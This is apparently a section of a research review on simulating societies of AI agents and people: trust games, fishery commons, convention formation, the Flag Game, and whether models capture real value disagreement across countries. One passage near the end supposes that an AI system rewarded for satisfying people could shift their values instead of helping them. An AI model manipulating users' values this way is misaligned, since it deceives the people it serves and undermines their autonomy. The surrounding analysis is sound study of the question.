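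Better verification would help most with factual trust. An AI delegate could check donations or supply chains without a person inspecting anyone's home, although it would still monitor people's behavior. It is less clear that AI could establish what someone would have done without a deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would let groups with opposed values trade without trusting each other. The same technology could also make threats more credible.

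## What do simulations with language-model agents show?

Instead of calculating what ideal players would do, researchers can give the rules of a game to many copies of a language model and record what happens. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, do this with a trust game. Their simulation has the four usual parts:

1. **Profiles.** Each agent gets a description based on a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, including age, country, education and social class.
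2. **Prompts.** A text gives the model its profile, its role and the rules, and asks for a decision.
3. **An interaction rule.** A sender has 10 dollars and can give some of it to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples the gift, and the receiver decides how much to return.
4. **A measured outcome.** Here it is the amounts sent and returned.

If both players want only money and meet once, the receiver would keep any money sent, so the sender sends nothing. The sender ends with 10 and the receiver with 0, although they would have had 30 to share if the sender had given all 10. In the simulation, agents did send money, and for most amounts, senders got back more than they gave. Agents with more education or a higher social class sent more.

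Simulations can reveal behaviour that an equilibrium analysis would miss. But nobody checks whether an agent could have done better by acting differently, so the behaviour might not last once agents or their owners learn from experience. The payoffs are also only described in a prompt, and the model may respond to other wording in that prompt.

### A billion agents

Guan and colleagues' software, Light Society, also simulated how opinions spread among one billion agents. The best-connected fifth were "influencers" and the rest were their audience. Each agent agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". In each of 100 rounds, 1 per cent of the influencers contacted their audience, whose members could then change their own opinions.

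In the billion-agent run, the agents looked up their reactions in a table instead of querying a language model. To build the table, Guan and colleagues first had Gemini 2.0 Flash decide the results of about 400,000 encounters on each topic. They then trained a small neural network, the surrogate, to imitate those decisions, and stored its output for every combination of two profiles and two opinions, which made 900 million entries.

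About 100,000 agents shared each of the 10,000 profiles. Two agents with the same profile and opinion always reacted identically to the same kind of influencer. In Cont and Hu's terms, adding copies reduces the error from having a finite population but not the error from leaving out differences between people.

In the validation test, with 10,000 agents, Guan and colleagues replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the language-model calls with the surrogate. The opinion curves had similar shapes and turning points each time. This is good evidence that the surrogate can stand in for the language model, but it doesn't test whether either behaves like people. The surrogate's errors could also be large. Guan and colleagues compared five types of surrogate on the unemployment statement, using the version of each that best predicted individual encounters. Even the closest was off by 8.6 percentage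 points when estimating the share of encounters that changed an agent's opinion.

Five runs with a billion agents each gave almost identical results, with a standard deviation of at most 0.006 per cent of the average. The share of heads in 800 million coin tosses varies by about as much, so the small spread mostly reflects the number of agents. Changing the language or the density of the network made far more difference than repeating a run. In encounters about short videos, 30 per cent of listeners changed their minds when the language was Chinese and 25 per cent when it was French. In a separate test with 1,000 agents, about a third supported the statement after 20 simulated days on sparse networks, compared with 5 to 16 per cent on dense ones.

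The headline number is therefore an achievement in computing. Guan and colleagues themselves recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test on real people.

### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether agents can preserve a shared resource. In one scenario, they fish in the same lake every month and can discuss how much to take. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version without discussion. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 units, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

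Suppose five agents share a lake that starts with 100 units. If each takes 10 units a round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and each agent gets 120 over the whole game. If each takes 20 in the first round, the lake is empty and they get nothing more.

Agents are still tempted to take too much. If one agent takes an extra unit, the lake recovers only to 98, and the group must take 2 units less in the next round to restore it. If the five agents share that reduction equally, each loses 0.4 units, so the greedy agent still gains 0.6 overall. With only two agents, the greedy agent would gain nothing, because each would bear half of the 2-unit loss.

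Most groups failed to preserve the resource in the original experiments. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the main reason was that models didn't think through the long-term consequences of what they took. The greedy agent in the calculation above, by contrast, understands the consequences perfectly. More capable models might also foresee the consequences and still have a reason to overfish. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

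Experimenters can also give the agents a hint. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that gives the amount each agent can take before the stock starts to shrink, which would be 10 units here. If a group succeeds only with this hint, it can follow good advice, but it hasn't shown that it would have found the limit itself.

Newer versions of GovSim change the institutions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine agents, move resources between them or expel someone. In the harshest setting, fishing can't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, one agent can take everything left in the pool, whereas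 all agents have the same rights in the original GovSim.

These groups are very small. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses teams of three or five agents, and all the agents in a team run on the same model, as in CT-Bench. The agents also all have the same kind of goal, so the experiments test conflict over how much each agent gets, not over values.

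### Agreeing on a word

Some simulations study which of several equally good equilibria a population reaches. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Random choices would earn −35 points on average, while a population that always used the same letter would earn 100. Equilibrium analysis can't predict which letter the population will settle on, because all ten work equally well.

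The agents remembered only their last five encounters and were not told in the prompt that they belonged to a population. With all four models tested, the agents still settled on a shared letter, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on a shared letter.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. This bias came from how agents reacted to experience. When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 55 per cent of the time after failing with Q and then M, and 85 per cent of the time after failing in the reverse order. The two figures would add up to 100 if the model treated the letters alike, but they add up to 140, which shows a bias towards M.

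A committed group could get the others to switch from an established letter, but the group had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the share was about 25 per cent.

In a follow-up, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the number of agents affects this bias. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose either of two words after each of the 1,365 possible memories, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger populations. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no preference on their own, but the results became more predictable as the population grew:

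| Agents | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A group of agents can settle on an option that its members choose less often when alone. A single Llama 3.1 agent chose "straight" more often than "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A developer who tests one agent, or a small group, could therefore be wrong about what a large population will do.

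Flint and colleagues explain the large populations with a mean-field equation. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents with memory $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting one with memory $j$. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term counts agents that lose memory $k$ and the second counts those that gain it. The distribution of memories stops changing when the two balance. As in a mean-field game, the distribution then reproduces itself, but the agents act as the language model tends to and need not play best responses. The simulations matched the equation's predictions above a certain population size, which ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents depending on the model and the words.

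### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that language models were probably trained on descriptions of such experiments. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the rules resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted that the whole population would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing published results instead of developing a convention.

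In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models thought they had a single partner. If every agent had stuck with its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Published research also contains no prediction that M should beat Q, and no figure for how many committed agents it takes to reverse a convention.

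The reply is convincing about which convention wins and how it can change, but less so about the agents agreeing at all, since a model that knows it should match its partner is already more likely to agree. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing games that no model has seen, but admit that such games are hard to make relevant to human behaviour. They add that prior knowledge can affect people's play too, because economics students are more likely than others to play the equilibrium they have studied.

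### When larger groups split

Populations don't always become more uniform as they grow. NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (July 2026) announced an experiment in which accuracy peaked at about 16 agents, and *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) describes it in detail. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag and must work out the country. In the main experiment, GPT-4o agents talk in random pairs and remember the last eight messages. The measure of success is the share of agents that end up with the right country, and agents receive no individual payoffs.

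Small groups often agreed on the wrong country. Larger groups did so less often, but they increasingly split between the right country and one with a similar flag. In one example with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru, whose flags can both match a piece with only red and white.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain the split by how often clear evidence appears. If a share $a$ of pieces points clearly to one country, the probability that at least one of $N$ agents has such a piece is $1-(1-a)^N$. For example, $a$ might be 20 per cent for France and 3 per cent for Peru.

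| Agents | Someone has clear evidence for France | Someone has clear evidence for Peru |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 11% |
| 16 | 97% | 39% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 86% |

An agent with clear evidence rarely changes its mind and keeps persuading those whose pieces are ambiguous. When both kinds of evidence are present, neither side can persuade everyone. This explains the split but not the fall in accuracy, since more evidence still supports the right country. To reproduce that fall, Pavlova and Tanaka must also assume which way agents with ambiguous pieces lean.

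The word experiments had no such private evidence, which may be why their populations nearly always agreed. Personality can also prevent agreement. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), populations of highly agreeable agents converged on one opinion, while highly neurotic ones stayed in two stable camps. The profiles that researchers write can therefore affect whether a simulated society is polarised.

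### How well do the agents stand in for people?

Agents that run on one model aren't independent. Kim and colleagues' work on shared mistakes suggests that using several models would only partly fix this. Suppose the errors that agents make in imitating people have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. An average over $n$ agents is then only as accurate as an average over

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

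agents with independent errors. If $\rho$ is just 0.01, a billion agents are worth about 100.

Results also depend on the wording of prompts and the model used. When all agents in the Flag Game could see one another's guesses, changing the instructions about how to use those guesses raised accuracy from 54 to 81 per cent. Teams of GPT-4o agents did better than teams of GPT-5.4 agents when agents talked in pairs, but worse when all agents could see all the guesses.

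Comparisons with human experiments give mixed results. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with earlier results from people. In the trust game, people sent 6.0 dollars on average, but only 3.6 when the receiver couldn't return anything. GPT-4 sent 6.9 dollars in the first case and 6.3 in the second. Xie and colleagues consider this a close match because both sent more when they could expect something back. But the possibility of a return added 2.4 dollars to what people sent and only 0.6 to what GPT-4 sent. A model of how people respond to incentives would need to reproduce the size of this effect.

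Light Society's agents came closer to human behaviour in the ultimatum game, the take-it-or-leave-it split that Song and colleagues used to study fairness. The agents offered 41 per cent on average, and people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. However, when Flint Ashery and colleagues informally asked models about this game in early 2024, most of the answers gave published research as the basis for the models' choices. The close match could therefore be partly due to memorised research. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also cites SimBench, a 2026 comparison of models with twenty sets of human data, in which even the strongest models matched people's behaviour only modestly.

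The agents' poor match with people matters less if the question is how AI agents will behave. These experiments are direct evidence about the models they used, though newer models have since replaced many of them. A world with many developers would mix different models, but both studies of conventions used only one model in each population. In the Flag Game, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were more accurate than teams of either model alone.

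## How much of real disagreement about values do the models capture?

People's values can differ in at least six ways. The town that has to choose between a clinic, a school and a park could contain all of them:

- People want different things. Bill's first choice is the clinic and Rose's is the park.
- They care to different degrees. Losing the school might mildly disappoint Sam but ruin the plans of a neighbour with four children.
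- They care about different beneficiaries. One resident wants the clinic for her own family, another wants it for the whole region, and a third wants the park for the birds.
- They refuse different trade-offs. If the only site is an old graveyard, some residents may not accept any payment for building on it.
- Their values change, sometimes because somebody persuades them.
- Some values belong to groups. A minority can keep its language alive only together, so asking each member what they would pay for lessons may miss what the group wants.

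A utility function can in theory represent the first three, since people may rank outcomes for any reason, but in practice each family of models simplifies even these.

| Model family | How it represents values | Distinct types it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | a cost that depends on one's own action and everyone's behaviour | one in the standard theory, several groups or a continuum in extensions | loyalties and grudges towards particular people |
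| Market | a utility function over one's own goods | one per person | concern for how others live |
| Aggregation | ratings, rankings or comparisons of options | one per person | strength of preference, if people only rank or compare |
| Competition | a user's utility function, close to a mixture of the providers' | one per user, but five providers' mixtures vary in only four independent ways | users far from every mixture, effects on others |
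| Delegation | one utility function per principal and one per delegate | one per principal, though most tests have two | disagreement within a group that shares a delegate |
| Human-AI bargaining | a payoff that rises with people's share of resources | one, or two if an elite bargains separately | most disagreement among people |
| Evolutionary | a payoff for each strategy | usually two or three strategies | anything people want besides the payoff |
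| Coalition | what each coalition can secure for its members | any number of groups, usually two or three | disagreement inside groups, people in several groups |

Humanity has the most to lose when bargaining with a powerful AI, but the models of this bargaining are among those that allow for the least disagreement among people.

### Differences between countries and within them

Most disagreement is within countries, even though countries are an obvious way for a modeller to divide people into groups. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* measured patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust and the tendency to return favours or take revenge in nearly 80,000 people from 76 countries. Differences between countries account for about 10 per cent of the variation overall, ranging from 7.0 per cent for taking revenge to 13.5 per cent for patience. Some of the variation within countries is measurement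 error, because people don't always give the same answer twice, but the share between countries stays below half even after a generous allowance for this.

Demographics don't explain much of the disagreement either. Country, age, gender and self-rated skill at maths together account for only 11 to 17 per cent of the variation, so a model that gives everyone with the same profile the same values will miss most of what people disagree about.

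Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion from three other datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity seemed to be shared within cultures and to differ between them.

Other results seem to contradict this. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together cover 156,658 people in 92 countries. A simple statistical model used a person's answers to identify which of five countries they came from, and was right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, also found that country separates people's answers better than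 gender, age, education or income does.

The two findings are compatible because small differences across many traits add up. If 10 per cent of the variation in a trait lies between countries, guessing which of two countries a person comes from using that trait alone is typically right about 59 per cent of the time. With fifty such independent traits, the guess would be right 95 per cent of the time. Someone's country can therefore be easy to guess from many traits, even though knowing it helps little in predicting what they think on any one question.

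Researchers often summarise national differences in values with two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two dimensions explain about 71 per cent of the variation between societies. But if only a tenth of all variation lies between societies, a country's position on these dimensions accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation among individuals. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different surveys.

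Mean-field models that sort people into groups need many more groups as the number of dimensions grows. With ten levels per dimension, two dimensions make 100 groups, which a computer can handle, but nine make a billion.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, collected by a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The scenarios varied nine factors, and visitors strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Among the 492,921 visitors who described themselves, the average preference on each factor pointed the same way in every group, whether they were split by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. However, about a quarter of choices went against the average preference for the young.

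Groups that rank options in the same order can also differ in how strongly they feel about them. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People in every country ranked the acceptability of the three sacrifices in the same order, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that acceptance was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones. A model that uses only rankings would miss this difference.

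### What people want from AI, and who is missing

Unlike general surveys, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers how people think an AI system should behave. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked with 21 language models and rated the answers. Most agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

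For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, such as a travel recommendation, participants chose among four answers, most of which expressed different values. In all five countries, many people leaned towards each of the four combinations of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions of values. Some of this spread is noise. Each person made only about seven relevant choices per dimension, so someone who picked at random would often appear to lean one way or the other.

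The 21 language models in the study varied far less than people did. In English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. This is a problem for the theory that competition protects users, because no mixture of secular models can be traditional, even though mixtures matched people better than single models did in the OpinionQA test. The narrow range may partly reflect how models answer by default. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four answers with diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. Like the OpinionQA test, the study measured models' answers and not their developers' aims.

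Every dataset has gaps. All of PRISM's participants spoke English, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that more than 40 per cent came from the United States or Britain. Most Moral Machine visitors who gave their age were under 30, and more were male than female, according to *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025). No one can survey animals or future generations, although many people's values concern them.

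One response is to generate the missing data. Agarwal and colleagues had language models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. The conversion lost some information, since the accuracy of guessing a person's country in the same five-country test fell from 89.4 per cent with the survey answers to 78.0 per cent with the comparisons. Simulated people are an even less reliable substitute for missing respondents. Jian and colleagues found that models imitate people from wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately, so the simulations are worst for many of the people whom existing data represent least.

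### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Many of the models add up utilities, which assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's. Choices alone can't establish this, because tripling every number in someone's utility function leaves it describing the same preferences. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons between people therefore rest on value judgements rather than observation.

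PRISM used rating scales to record how strongly people feel, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are. A strict rater who gives a 70 might be more enthusiastic than a generous rater who gives a 90.

Many conclusions don't need such comparisons. Nash equilibrium, Pareto-efficiency, the first welfare theorem and the folk theorem use only how each person compares their own outcomes. Nash's bargaining solution doesn't need them either, because it multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. Suppose the town's disagreement point is 0 for everybody. The product of Bill's, Rose's and Sam's ratings is $7 \times 7 \times 6 = 294$ for the school and 0 for the clinic and the park. Tripling Bill's ratings triples every product, so the school still wins.

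Conclusions about totals and averages don't fully hold, including the claim that the school has the highest total, the distortion figures for RLHF, and Sourbut and colleagues' bound on lost welfare. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a rough comparison of people's units can be enough. For example, the school has the highest total as long as nobody's units are more than $8/3$ times as large as anybody else's.

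### Refusing to trade

Markets and bargaining work by compensating people, which assumes that everyone would accept some amount of compensation. Psychologists call a value sacred if people refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. *What Kinds of Value Motives* notes that people tend to see moralised issues as objective and non-negotiable.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues found the backlash against offers of money in experiments published in 2007. Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students judged hypothetical peace deals. Those who held the disputed issue sacred were angrier if a deal included money, and less angry if it included a painful symbolic concession by the other side.

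Surveys can hide such refusals. The Moral Machine made visitors choose whom to spare, and they strongly preferred to spare the young. But as Awad and colleagues report, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction based on age. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option of treating everyone equally, and most chose it.

Some refusals to trade one value for another, however, are weaker than they sound. A hospital with a fixed budget makes trade-offs between lives and money every day, and Philip Tetlock's experiments suggest that people accept such trade-offs more easily when nobody describes them as putting a price on a life.

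If people really refuse to give up some goods for any amount of others, the first welfare theorem can still hold, because its proof doesn't assume they would accept such trades. But standard proofs that a competitive equilibrium exists assume that a large enough gain in one good can make up for a small loss of another.

The Coase theorem is more vulnerable. If 1 per cent of households won't accept any payment for letting the delivery truck through, a street of 40 households has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly does. One refusal keeps the truck out if residents hold the right to decide. If the truck's operator holds it, the household that objects can offer only as much money as it has, which may not be enough to keep the truck out. Both outcomes can be Pareto-efficient, but the truck's route now depends on who held the right at the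 start.

Refusals also make Pareto-efficiency much less useful as a standard. In the public-good game, the outcome where nobody contributes was inefficient because everyone wanted the good. If one person in eight billion objects to the good and won't accept compensation, that outcome becomes efficient. With billions of people, almost any change will violate somebody's sacred value, so nearly every situation is efficient, however bad it is for everyone else. An efficient equilibrium is then easy to find, but we learn almost nothing from its efficiency about how well it serves people's values.

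### Values that change

Nearly all the models keep preferences fixed, but real values can shift within a generation. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 per cent in the country's first World Values Survey to 18 per cent in its latest. In Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

AI systems can cause some of this change. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI writing assistant favoured one side moved towards that side, both in their writing and in a later survey. Agarwal and colleagues also cite evidence that writing with Western-leaning models makes the values people express more alike. These studies don't show how long the effects last. National values have moved further apart since 1981 despite global media, so worldwide convergence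 is not inevitable.

Even slow influence on people's values would matter if it accumulated. If everyone moved 1 per cent closer to an AI system's position each month, their distance from that position would shrink by 45 per cent in five years. A model based on today's values would then greatly overstate the remaining disagreement.

When preferences change, it is also unclear which ones should count. If an AI system persuades Bill to prefer his blue cap, keeping it becomes efficient, although Rose still has the red cap she doesn't want. A provider could also meet the convex-hull condition by changing the user's values instead of serving them. A system rewarded for satisfying people has an incentive to do this whenever persuading them is easier than helping them.

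The theorems still apply to interactions too short for values to change much. Over longer periods, an outcome is clearly better for someone only if it is better by both their old and new values. Where these conflict, researchers can use game theory to predict what people will do, but not to decide which values to respect.

### What a calibrated model would need

The numbers in a calibrated model come from evidence rather than convenience. Calibrating a model of many AI systems and billions of people would require four kinds of measurement.

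To capture real disagreement, a model would need the distribution of values among individuals as well as national averages. Large samples alone don't provide this. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of only 14 each. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) deals with sparse data by estimating individuals and their groups together, using the group's norm as a first guess about each member. But when someone has given few answers, this pulls their estimate towards the group and can hide unusual views.

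The model would also need people's group memberships. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) used surveys from up to 105 countries to divide each country's respondents into two clusters of people with similar opinions. They found that people disagree mainly over cultural issues. The method finds groups that party labels miss, but it puts everyone in one of two clusters, even people who belong to several overlapping groups or to none.

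The size of groups and how far apart their values are both affect who gets their way. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) studies a system that combines people's moral preferences, and assumes that everyone within a group agrees. Suppose the system averages the weights that people put on different moral factors, and every kind of dilemma is equally common. If a third of people have weights unrelated to the majority's, this minority wins about 30 per cent of its disputes with the majority. If the two groups' weights are mostly opposed, at an angle of 150 degrees, the minority wins only about 16 per cent.

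The third requirement is a measure of what people stand to gain or lose. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* asked about specific sums of money, scaled to incomes in each country. But comparable figures for decisions by AI systems would require new surveys or experiments.

Finally, the model would need people's bargaining positions, including their wealth, votes, control of computing and prospects if talks fail. Researchers can already match the survey in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* to respondents' incomes in the Gallup World Poll. People's prospects if talks fail, called disagreement points, are much harder to measure because they depend on events that haven't happened.

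None of the works above estimates a game from all this. Guan and colleagues built their simulated trust game on real survey profiles, but a language model made the choices. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) calibrates simulated people to Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, but the simulated people answer survey questions and don't play against one another.

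*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it estimates its participants' values from real decisions. It treats each country as a single voter and uses Moral Machine data to estimate how much weight the country puts on each of 24 moral features. It then generates 100 random policies for self-driving cars. In one version, a country approves a policy if it agrees with the policy on more than half of the dilemmas it has a strong opinion about. This is an easy test to pass, since a random policy has about an even chance of passing it for any given country. The model is also a voting model rather than a game, because the countries can't bargain, threaten one another or misreport their values.
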